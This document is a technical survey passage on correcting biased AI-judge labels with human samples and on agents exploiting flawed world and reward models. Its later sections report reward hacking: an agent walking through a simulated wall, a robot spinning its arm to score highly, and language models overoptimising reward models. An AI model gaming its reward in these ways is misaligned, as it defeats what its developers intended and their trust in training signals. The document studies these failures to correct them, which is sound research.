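*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method for removing that error. An AI judge labels every item, people label a small random sample of them, and comparing the two sets of labels on that sample shows the judge's average error.

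Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new chatbot to the old one. The judge compares 100,000 pairs of answers and prefers the new chatbot in 70% of them. People then compare 500 of those pairs and prefer the new chatbot in 62%, while the judge prefers it in 71% of the same 500. The judge therefore overestimates how often people prefer the new chatbot by about 9 points, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 9 = 61%.

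This estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is, because the same bias affects both the 500 pairs and the 100,000. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method requires no assumptions about the quality of the AI's predictions, but needs human labels on a representative sample.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected estimate as

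σ_f²/N + σ_ε²/n

for N AI labels and n human ones. Here σ_f² is the variance of the AI labels and σ_ε² is the variance of the difference between the human and AI label on the same item. More AI labels shrink the first term towards zero, but only more human labels or a better judge can shrink the second.

A poor judge can make the estimate noisier than human labels alone. If human and AI labels have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, their difference has a variance of 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is less than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by giving the judge's contribution an adjustable weight λ:

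estimate = human average + λ × (AI average on all items − AI average on the human-labelled items)

With λ = 1 this is the full correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. When the two kinds of label have equal variance and AI labels are unlimited, the best λ is simply ρ. The variance is then 1 − ρ² times that of the human labels alone, so n human labels do the work of

n / (1 − ρ²)

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) expresses the same result as the fraction of human labels a developer can save while reaching the same accuracy, which is ρ².

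### How good must the judge be?

When people and the judge both choose each answer half the time, ρ is twice their rate of agreement, minus 1. The table uses this rule to convert agreement into savings.

| Agreement | Correlation ρ | n human labels are worth | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 1.1n | 9% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.6n | 36% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.8n | 64% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.3n | 81% |

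Many of the judges described so far would save few human labels. Sun and colleagues' judges agreed with users on about two-thirds of pairs of reports. At that rate of agreement, 1,000 human labels combined with a judge's labels would be as useful as about 1,120 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues' best judge agreed with people on 78% of summaries, which would raise that figure to about 1,460.

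Noise in the human labels also limits the correlation. If each person agrees with the majority 80% of the time, a judge that always predicts the majority answer has a correlation of only 0.6 with individual answers.

These figures also require an unlimited supply of AI labels. With ten AI labels for each human one, the multiplier falls from 5.3 to 3.8 at ρ = 0.9, but only from 1.6 to 1.5 at ρ = 0.6. It is therefore worth buying more AI labels when the judge is better.

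Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the correction can at most halve the number of true labels needed, so the multiplier can't exceed 2. This limit applies to any new model that outperforms every available judge.

With very few human labels, even tuning λ is risky. For normally distributed data, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* reports that the tuned method beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.2 for 27 labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) adds that when the same human labels set λ and produce the estimate, a standard calculation always makes the variance look smaller than it would be without the judge, even if the judge is useless. Setting λ on separate labels avoids this but leaves fewer labels for the estimate.

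### A multiplier or an addition

Uncorrected synthetic labels, when weighted optimally, are worth a fixed number of extra human labels, at most 1/b² if their bias is b. Correcting them instead multiplies the effective number of human labels. The table compares the two approaches for b = 0.05 and ρ = 0.6, with unlimited synthetic labels.

| Human labels | Worth with uncorrected synthetic labels | Worth with correction |
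|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 156 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,563 |
| 10,000 | 10,400 | 15,625 |

The two methods are equal at about 711 human labels. With fewer, the learner does better to accept the small bias, because a correction based on so few labels is noisy. With a bias of 0.2, the uncorrected synthetic labels are worth at most 25 human ones, and correction is better from about 44 human labels. Correction also doesn't require the learner to know the bias, which it would need to choose the best weight for uncorrected labels.

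Correction requires people and the judge to label the same items, so it doesn't directly apply to items that a model invented. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, address this by generating each synthetic text from a real one, so that the two are related. When errors on the synthetic texts help to predict errors on the real ones, their method uses the synthetic texts to make the estimate more precise. Otherwise, the estimate is about as precise as it would be with the human labels alone, at least in large samples.

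### Correcting a training loss

So far, the correction has applied to an average, such as a win rate. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Their version, Debiased DPO, minimises

(average loss on AI labels) − (average of w × [loss on AI label − loss on human label])

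The first average covers a large set of pairs that only the judge has labelled, and the second covers a smaller set that people have labelled too. When the two labels agree, the losses in the square brackets cancel and the pair has no effect. When they disagree, the pair pushes the model away from the judge's choice and towards the person's. If the judge favours long answers and people don't, the judge's labels teach the model to write longer answers, and the disagreements counteract this.

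The weight w is needed when different models wrote the two sets of responses. For example, a developer might combine human labels from an old public dataset with AI labels on a new model's responses. The judge's errors on the old responses are then used to estimate its errors on the new ones, so the old pairs that most resemble the new data should count more. Xia and colleagues compute a density ratio for each response, which is its probability in the AI-labelled data divided by its probability in the human-labelled data, and multiply the ratios for the two responses in a pair to get w. If answers with bullet points are three times as common in the new data as in the old, a pair with two such answers gets a weight of nine. They estimate the ratios with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sources.

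Their main theorem limits how far the trained model's average reward can fall short of the best achievable. Up to a constant factor, the limit is

(v/N)^¼ + (vν/n)^¼ + √ν × (error in w)

where v measures the complexity of the model and ν is the share of pairs on which the judge and people disagree. The second term depends on ν/n, so if disagreement falls from 40% to 10%, a quarter as many human labels keep this term the same. The third term disappears if one model wrote both sets of responses.

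Halving either of the first two terms takes 16 times as many labels, or four times as many under stricter conditions. The omitted factor also grows as the starting model's smallest probability for any response shrinks. That probability is tiny for a response of several sentences, so the theorem shows what the error depends on, but a developer can't use it to work out how many labels to buy. It also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the human-labelled data includes every kind of response found in the AI-labelled data.

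Another assumption is that rewards stay within a fixed range. When the labels disagree, the difference between the two losses is proportional to the model's reward difference, so without this limit the total loss would keep falling as the model raised the person's choice further above the judge's. Similar pairs in the AI-labelled set usually keep the gap from growing too large, but without them a flexible model could overreact to one mistaken click.

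### Does the correction work in training?

Xia and colleagues tested Debiased DPO on three tasks, each with a deliberately biased AI judge. In film review completion, the judge favoured the first response listed. In Reddit post summarisation, it favoured longer responses, and in conversation, it favoured responses to which its own model assigned a higher probability. This is a harder test than the main one in *ABC-Align* (2026), which adds random errors to test a similar correction for reward models.

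The judges agreed with the reference labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. Those reference labels came from models, not people. A sentiment classifier labeled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the other two tasks. The learner had reference labels for 20% of the pairs and biased labels for the rest.

The table gives each trained model's win rate against the starting model for film reviews, and against a response from the dataset for the other tasks.

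| Task (scored by) | Plain mixing | Debiased DPO | All reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (sentiment classifier) | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries (Haiku) | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries (GPT-6 Luna) | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Conversation (Haiku) | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Conversation (GPT-6 Luna) | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between plain mixing and a full set of reference labels. For the last two tasks, the results scored by GPT-6 Luna are more independent evidence, because that model supplied no training labels. The gains in conversation are small compared with the margin of error, which is about 1.9 points on each figure and does not include variation between training runs.

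On summaries, Xia and colleagues also varied the share of reference labels. With Haiku scoring, Debiased DPO with 10% reference labels did slightly better than plain mixing with 30% (73.4% against 72.5%), and with GPT-6 Luna scoring the two were about equal. On this task, correcting the judge helped about as much as tripling the number of reference labels. Real people would probably be less consistent than Haiku, so the same number of human labels might give a noisier correction.

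### When a few labels carry the correction

Large density ratios can waste most of the human labels. Suppose a learner has 1,000 human-labelled pairs, of which 990 have a weight of 0.5 and ten have a weight of 50. The ten pairs then account for about half of the total weight. The standard formula for effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives about 39 labels. One wrong label among the ten would have as much influence as 100 wrong labels among the others.

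A common remedy is *clipping*, which replaces weights outside a chosen range with the nearest allowed value. This reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. If the ten pairs represent a kind of answer that the new model writes often, cutting their weight from 50 to 1.25 leaves that kind of answer with almost no influence on the correction.

Xia and colleagues tested clipping on summaries with DIPO, a related method that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Allowing weights from 0.8 to 1.25 worked better than 0.7 to 1.43, so here the extra noise from the wider range mattered more than the extra accuracy. For Debiased DPO, estimating the density ratios instead of setting them all to 1 raised the win rate by about half a percentage point, less than the margin of error. The ratios may matter more when the two sets of responses are less alike.

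### Sending people the doubtful pairs

When people label a random sample, they spend much of their time confirming easy answers that the judge got right. *Targeted labelling* instead sends them the pairs that the judge probably got wrong.

A cheap way to find such pairs is to collect several AI votes on each pair and see whether they differ. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested this on corrections of grammatical errors. When three AI votes were unanimous, the label matched the human consensus 77% of the time, compared with 58% when the votes were split. Each group had only 50 pairs, so these figures are rough. People also agreed with each other less on the split pairs, so the human labels collected by targeting such pairs tend to be noisier than average.

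Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the doubtful pairs:

1. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. For each pair, the program subtracts the reward of the labelled loser from that of the labelled winner. A large positive difference means that the label fits the general pattern. A difference near zero or below it suggests a hard case or a mistake.
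3. The program reverses the labels with the most negative differences, and people label the pairs next in line.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels that look most reliable. The cycle then starts again.

Xu and colleagues ran this on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest. People labelled 6% of Anthropic's dataset and 7% of TL;DR. The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% on Anthropic's dataset, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. The table shows how often a judge preferred the final language model to its starting point.

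| Labels used in training | Anthropic's dataset | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The same number of human labels helped much more when they were targeted. But the experiment reused "human" labels from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones. Xu and colleagues had first trained a reward model on all of these labels and reversed every one that differed from its prediction, because human mistakes would otherwise be concentrated among the doubtful pairs. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and 20% in TL;DR. The resulting labels are unusually consistent and follow patterns that a reward model is known to be able to learn. Real annotators would make mistakes on the very pairs selected for them,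 so 6–7% is probably too optimistic.

Accuracy depended on how the human and AI labels were combined, as well as on finding the right pairs. In a separate test on Anthropic's dataset, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. When Xu and colleagues simply pooled the labels, without repeating the human ones or leaving out doubtful AI ones, accuracy reached only 75.8%, again about the same as with no human labels.

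### Using human labels to guide AI judges

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a small amount of human checking to clean up a very large collection of existing pairs, SynPref-40M. In the first stage, people checked pairs under a strict protocol, and a reward model was tested on the results. For each pair the model got wrong, the program retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs for AI judges to label, and for each pair it got right with only 60% confidence, the program retrieved four. The judges saw similar human-labelled pairs as examples when labelling.

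After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million pairs, some labelled by people and some by AI. In the second stage, reward models and AI judges filtered the rest of the collection without human involvement, which brought the total to 26 million. People therefore checked at most about 4% of the final data. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

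Tests on a single round suggest that the human work mattered most. Filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. When the AI judges were shown similar human-labelled examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than with AI judges alone. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model.

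The help annotators received also made a large difference. Their labels raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had guidelines written for each pair, and by 3.2 points when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. A developer who can afford only a few human labels may therefore do better to spend more on each one. These tests didn't compare targeted human checking with random checking, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right pairs.

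### Why targeting complicates the correction

The judge's average error on a targeted sample is a misleading estimate of its average error on all pairs. Suppose a judge overrates a new chatbot by 40 points on hard pairs, which make up 2,000 of 10,000 pairs, and makes no errors on the rest. Its overall bias is 8 points. If people label half of the hard pairs (1,000) and 5% of the easy ones (400), the average error on the labeled pairs is 29 points. Subtracting 29 points instead of 8 would make the new chatbot look 21 points worse than it is.

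The learner can correct this by dividing each label's contribution by the probability that the pair was chosen. Each hard pair then counts twice and each easy pair 20 times, which brings the estimate back to 8 points. This works only if the learner knows the probabilities and none of them is zero. If people never label easy pairs, the learner can't tell from the labels whether the judge is right about those pairs.

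RLTHF is exposed to this problem. If the judge consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns that preference from the judge's labels. It then treats the judge's mistakes as clear cases, so the method doesn't send them to people. Xu and colleagues do ask people to check some of the labels that look reliable, but the checked labels make up less than 0.1% of the data. That is enough to reveal a judge that is wrong about most easy cases, but it could miss a bias that affects only a few of them.

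*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem on websites where people compare chatbots. These sites often use earlier votes to choose which two models to show, for example by concentrating on models with similar scores. The rankings can still be very uncertain. In October 2026, the top model on one site's mathematics leaderboard could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

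PP-Rank adds an AI judge's predictions on prompts that nobody has voted on and uses the human votes to correct them. It divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would show that pair of models at that moment. Without this step, the pairs shown most often have too much influence, and the ranking can be wrong even with unlimited votes if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe people's choices exactly. PP-Rank also sets a separate λ for each pair of models, so the judge's predictions can count heavily in some comparisons and very little in others.

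Sargent and colleagues prove that a site with an imperfect judge must keep choosing some pairs at random. The better the judge, the less random choice the site needs for a given level of certainty. In simulations, using the judge this way let the site show cheaper comparisons more often, cutting costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But the site can't make the other comparisons too rare. If it shows a pair of models only 1% of the time, each vote on that pair counts 100 times, so a few careless votes can distort the ranking.

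## What goes wrong when an agent is optimised against generated data?

A test before agent training measures a reward model's errors on sampled cases, but the agent then favours whichever behaviours score highest. Suppose the model scores 999 of 1,000 possible behaviours correctly and overrates the remaining one, a bad behaviour, by 10 points. Its average error is 0.01 points, and a random test could easily miss the bad behaviour. If the extra 10 points put that behaviour ahead of all the others, an agent that searches thoroughly will choose it on every run, with an error of 10 points each time.

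So although the corrections in the previous section improve average accuracy, they don't guarantee a better agent. World models, reward models and AI judges can all contain such errors, and each needs a different remedy.

### The agent that walks through a wall

*RENEW* describes a maze whose world model wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall. In simulation, the agent can reach the goal in three steps by cutting through the wall or in seven by taking the open route. An agent trained in this simulator learns the three-step route and walks into the wall in the real maze, a failure researchers call *model exploitation*.

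Human comparisons can make the problem worse. Someone asked which run does the task better may well pick the faster one, and the reward model then learns to reward the false shortcut. ReQueST shows people the behaviour that its reward model rates highest, but this doesn't help if errors in the footage lead them to approve of it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that errors of this type are nearly unavoidable. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of strategies in the opposite order from reality. For any agent that can adjust the probabilities of its actions by small amounts, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks all strategies exactly as reality does. This result excludes cases where every strategy scores the same.

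The proof considers small changes to a strategy. If some change raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one, the strategies before and after the change form the exploitable pair. If no such change exists, the two rewards must rank all strategies identically. The theorem holds even among strategies that are close to the best, but the two strategies in the pair may differ only slightly.

A second theorem limits how large the difference can be. Suppose the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and the world model's probability for any outcome of a single action is wrong by at most δ. Then the model and reality can't disagree about a pair by more than ε each, in opposite directions, if the agent looks no further ahead than

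H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here, looking H steps ahead means multiplying a reward by 1 − 1/H for each further step into the future. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the limit on H is 11 steps. Making the model 100 times as accurate raises the limit only to 101 steps, because small errors compound over a long plan.

Short plans may explain why some agents show little sign of exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on one task, swinging a two-jointed arm upright, and found only small differences over 30 test runs. This is probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned after every step, so it could correct for a wrong prediction before acting on the next one.

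### Asking which run is realistic

*RENEW* proposes asking people which of two simulated runs is more physically realistic, whatever the runs achieve. People can do this without knowing how to solve the maze, because they know that walls are solid. Their answers train the world model without using the reward model.

The method uses the Bradley–Terry model with an unusual score. In place of a run's reward, it uses the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to the run. For two single steps, the predicted chance that a person finds A more realistic than B then simplifies to

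p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

where p is the world model's probability for each step. Suppose the model gives passing through a wall a probability of 0.6 and stopping at it 0.2. It then predicts a 75% chance that a person will find passing through more realistic. When the person picks stopping, training lowers the first probability and raises the second.

Each answer carries little information compared with how much a world model has to predict. The researchers first trained world models from scratch on four small puzzle games, using untargeted comparisons. Matching a model trained on 1,000 observed steps took about a million labels, although in one game, a sliding-tile puzzle, the million labels gave a much lower error. At three seconds each, a million labels would take a person more than 800 hours.

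RENEW makes better use of labels by repairing an existing world model where it is weakest. It works in rounds:

1. The program measures uncertainty by how much several copies of the world model disagree.
2. The program chooses starting situations in proportion to that uncertainty and simulates steps from them.
3. A person compares the simulated steps for realism.
4. The world model trains on the answers, and the program measures the uncertainty again.

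In the repair test, the researchers trained world models on 500 recorded steps per copy and then used 1,600 labels to improve them. The table shows how often the models predicted the next step correctly.

| Maze | Before repair | Untargeted labels | Targeted labels (RENEW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
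| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Small errors at each step add up over a long simulation. If errors in the 10 × 10 maze were independent, a 20-step simulation would be error-free 7% of the time before repair and 57% of the time after. Even after repair, an agent searching for shortcuts would have many faulty simulations to choose from. The advantage of targeting also shrank in larger mazes, probably because the same 1,600 labels had to cover more squares.

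Untargeted labels can damage a world model that already works. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, 100,000 untargeted labels raised the model's prediction error by about 14%, while the same number of targeted labels lowered it by about a third. The researchers suggest that training on situations the model already predicts well can overwrite correct predictions.

A program, not a person, did the labelling in these experiments. It had access to the true rules and picked whichever simulated step was closer to what would really happen. People would easily reject a walk through a wall, but they might not notice a car that grips the road slightly too well. The experiments measured prediction errors, so they don't show how much less an agent would exploit a repaired model.

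### Keeping the agent in familiar territory

The usual defence against model exploitation is to make the agent avoid situations where the world model is uncertain, without changing the model itself. *RENEW* describes three versions. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward when copies of the world model disagree. MOReL ends a simulated run once the uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty.

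Suppose a route through the wall has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 3, while the open route has a predicted reward of 7 and a disagreement of 0.5. With a penalty of twice the disagreement, the scores become 4 and 6, so the agent takes the open route. The penalty requires no extra labels. But a real shortcut that nobody recorded would receive the same penalty as the false one, so the agent would never learn to use it.

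Caution and repair are both vulnerable to errors in the uncertainty estimate. If every copy of the world model learned the same mistake from the same recordings, the copies would agree, the penalty would be close to zero and RENEW would rarely make queries about the error. The estimate can also be high where the model is right, which may be why penalising uncertainty cut UBP2's success at opening a drawer by more than half.

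### How far can an agent push a reward model?

An agent that acts only in the real environment can still exploit its reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised a language model against each one. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the larger model's score, called the *gold reward*, rose and then fell.

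They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which is zero when the optimised model gives every answer the same probability as the original and grows as the two move apart. The simplest form of optimisation is *best-of-n sampling*, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Its KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward fitted the formula

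d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers would be ideal, and losing the whole gain would take 24 million answers. The researchers settled on the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they went up to 60,000.

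Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, followed a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Penalising KL divergence during training affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Random error in the scores can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then on average half of any increase in the score is real, so the true reward keeps rising, only more slowly than the score. For the true reward to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as the agent moves away from its starting point.

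*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in direct preference optimization and similar methods, and the reinforcement learning formula also fits them. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

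Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

In the theory, the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, so the best of m draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. Since M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, a learner can't expect to do better than the best of those 2M. Optimising until K is much larger than log M therefore adds no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

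To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model against the scores.

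Under this rule, adding cheap synthetic labels allows only a little more optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by about 40%, and doubling the gain would take about a trillion comparisons. These figures are optimistic for an AI judge, because the theory assumes that the labels depend on the true reward, with at most random noise.

### Right about the pairs for the wrong reason

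A reward model's errors can grow during optimisation because it has learned to predict preferences from the wrong feature. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that feeds a patient. Nearly every recorded movement approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model could predict preferences from how far forward the spoon was, without learning that the spoon should stop at the mouth. Such a model gives a higher score for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding them.

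The researchers trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 pairs of trajectories for each. They made the trajectories by adding random noise to a skilled agent's actions, as Brown and colleagues did for their constructed pairs. A script then labelled the pairs using the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
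|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it as fast as possible. Good trajectories in the training data were slightly faster than bad ones, so the learned reward favoured speed, even far beyond the speeds in the data. The learned rewards were higher for these failures than for the behaviour of agents trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation did not cause them.

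Noisy labels made the problem worse, and a developer who judges label quality by the reward model's test accuracy could miss this. Shen and colleagues found that reward models keep most of their accuracy when 30% of the labels are wrong. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on labels from two kinds of imperfect simulated user were at least as accurate on test pairs as those trained on a perfect user's labels, but the resulting agents did far worse.

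Removing irrelevant information from the reward model's input can help. The reaching robot improved almost in step with the number of irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, that the researchers removed. But removing relevant information can do great harm. When the reward model for feeding had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%.

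Reward models for text also rely on superficial features. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to suggest why a reward model prefers one answer to another, and tested each suggestion by editing the answers. Adding the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. Across three reward models, only 38% to 48% of the trained language model's suggestions passed both tests, so finding out what a reward model has learned is still hard.

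To correct a reward model's superficial preference, He and colleagues kept the answer that people had preferred and added the superficial feature to the rejected one. If the model favoured bold headings, they would add bold headings to the rejected answer. Training on such pairs reduced reward hacking on benchmark tests and largely preserved general accuracy. The method requires a list of the features to correct, and a new round of optimisation may exploit an unlisted one.

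### When old comparisons stop being relevant

Even a large set of correct comparisons can become a poor guide as the agent changes. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 100 words but dislike anything beyond that. If the original language model mostly writes answers of 50 to 100 words, a simple reward model will fit the comparisons well by scoring longer answers higher. After optimisation, the language model writes 300-word answers, and the reward model wrongly ranks them above the 100-word answers people prefer. More comparisons of the old answers would not correct this error, because people prefer the longer answer in most of them.

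Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, correct for this without collecting new labels. They pause training and retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs the current language model is likely to write. Each weight is a density ratio, as in Debiased DPO, but it compares the current language model with the original one.

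On Reddit summaries, a one-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries. One correction raised this to 71.4%, and a second raised it to 73.6%. A slightly larger model improved from 80.5% to 89.6% after two corrections. The gains in chatbot conversation were smaller, about three percentage points. A reward model supplied both the labels and the scores in all these tests.

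The weighting may explain only a small part of the gain. Because a few pairs can dominate, the researchers flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also changed the penalty that ordinary training applies when the language model moves away from its original version, measuring the distance from the most recent version instead. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training reached 59.6%, changing the penalty alone reached 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward model raised this only to 68.6%.

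Reweighting also can't add missing comparisons. If none of the old answers exceeds 100 words, the reward model can't learn that people dislike 300-word answers, whatever weights are used. Somebody has to judge new, longer answers.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much new judgements help. In each of four rounds, the current language model answered 1,000 instructions, a large reward model compared the answers in place of human judges, and a smaller reward model was trained on these comparisons. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and most versions of the method gained little after the third round.

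Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the newest or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, though part of the gain may come from having more data. Starting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go, while starting from the latest version often carried over damage from early rounds. A developer who collects new labels may therefore also need to discard the over-optimised model.

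### Judges that favour related models

A second AI judge can't expose a bias that it shares with the first. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on the output of related models. They trained small "student" models on answers from larger models and then used the larger models as judges.

They averaged two judges' win rates for the same student, then measured the bias as how far the win rate from the student's own judge exceeded that average, as a percentage of that average. For example, if a judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the bias is 20%. The bias averaged 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the judges, but was close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

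The bias depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, and on how the student learned.

| Student's training data and method | Average bias |
|---|---|
| Imitated answers from the judge itself | 23.6% |
| Imitated answers from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Imitated answers from another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| Imitated answers from a different series by the same developer | 2.8% |
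| Learned from the judge's comparisons (DPO) | 5.2% |

Generating only the labels therefore passed on much less bias than generating both the labels and the answers. Many projects generate both. Banerjee and colleagues did too, although their scoring judge came from a different developer. Mixing in human-written data reduced the bias in proportion to its share, but even a small amount of synthetic data left some bias.

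The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so recognition alone does not explain the bias. Writing style seems to be one cause, since rewriting the answers to neutralise their style roughly halved the bias between GPT and Gemini. Telling a judge to avoid bias did not help. On pairs with human labels, adjusting the judge's scores using a held-out set worked best, reducing a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

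### Learning from generated data again and again

A bias can also pass from one generation of models to the next. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, one student model was trained on a judge's answers, and a second was trained on the first student's answers to different instructions. The judge's bias towards the second student was 22.3%, almost as large as its bias towards a student trained directly on the judge's answers.

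Generated labels can also fail to keep a reward model up to date. Ackermann and colleagues compared their correction with an earlier method that samples answers from the current language model, labels them automatically and retrains the reward model on the result. In three of four tests, the earlier method did worse than leaving the reward model unchanged. On summaries, for instance, one model's win rate was 72.8% with the generated labels and 80.5% without them. They found no public code for the earlier method and wrote their own version, so the original might do better.

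Simple arithmetic shows how repeated training can go wrong. Suppose each model copies its predecessor's bias and adds b more in the same direction. After ten generations the bias is 10b. If a share f of the training data in every generation is new and real, the bias instead settles at

b(1 − f)/f

With 20% real data the bias levels off at 4b, and with 50% it levels off at b, so fresh data stops the decline in this example but does not remove the bias. Keeping old data also helps. If a developer starts with one real batch and adds ten generated batches of equal size without discarding anything, the average bias of the whole collection is about 2b. It keeps growing as batches are added, but more and more slowly.

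Repeatedly training models on the previous model's answers can also lose rare cases by chance, which is one form of *model collapse*. If 1% of a model's answers express doubt and the next model learns from a random sample of 200 answers, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 express doubt. Later models then have no examples of doubt to learn from unless someone adds real ones.

Filtering can replace fresh data if the filter detects the generator's errors. In the same arithmetic, a filter that removes a fifth of the accumulated bias in every generation works as well as 20% real data. Running a generated program can catch a bug whatever the generator's biases, and a second simulator can reject a movement that depends on a fault in the first. But an AI judge that favours long answers will not correct a generator that writes too many of them. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments, human filtering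 helped far more than filtering with AI judges alone.
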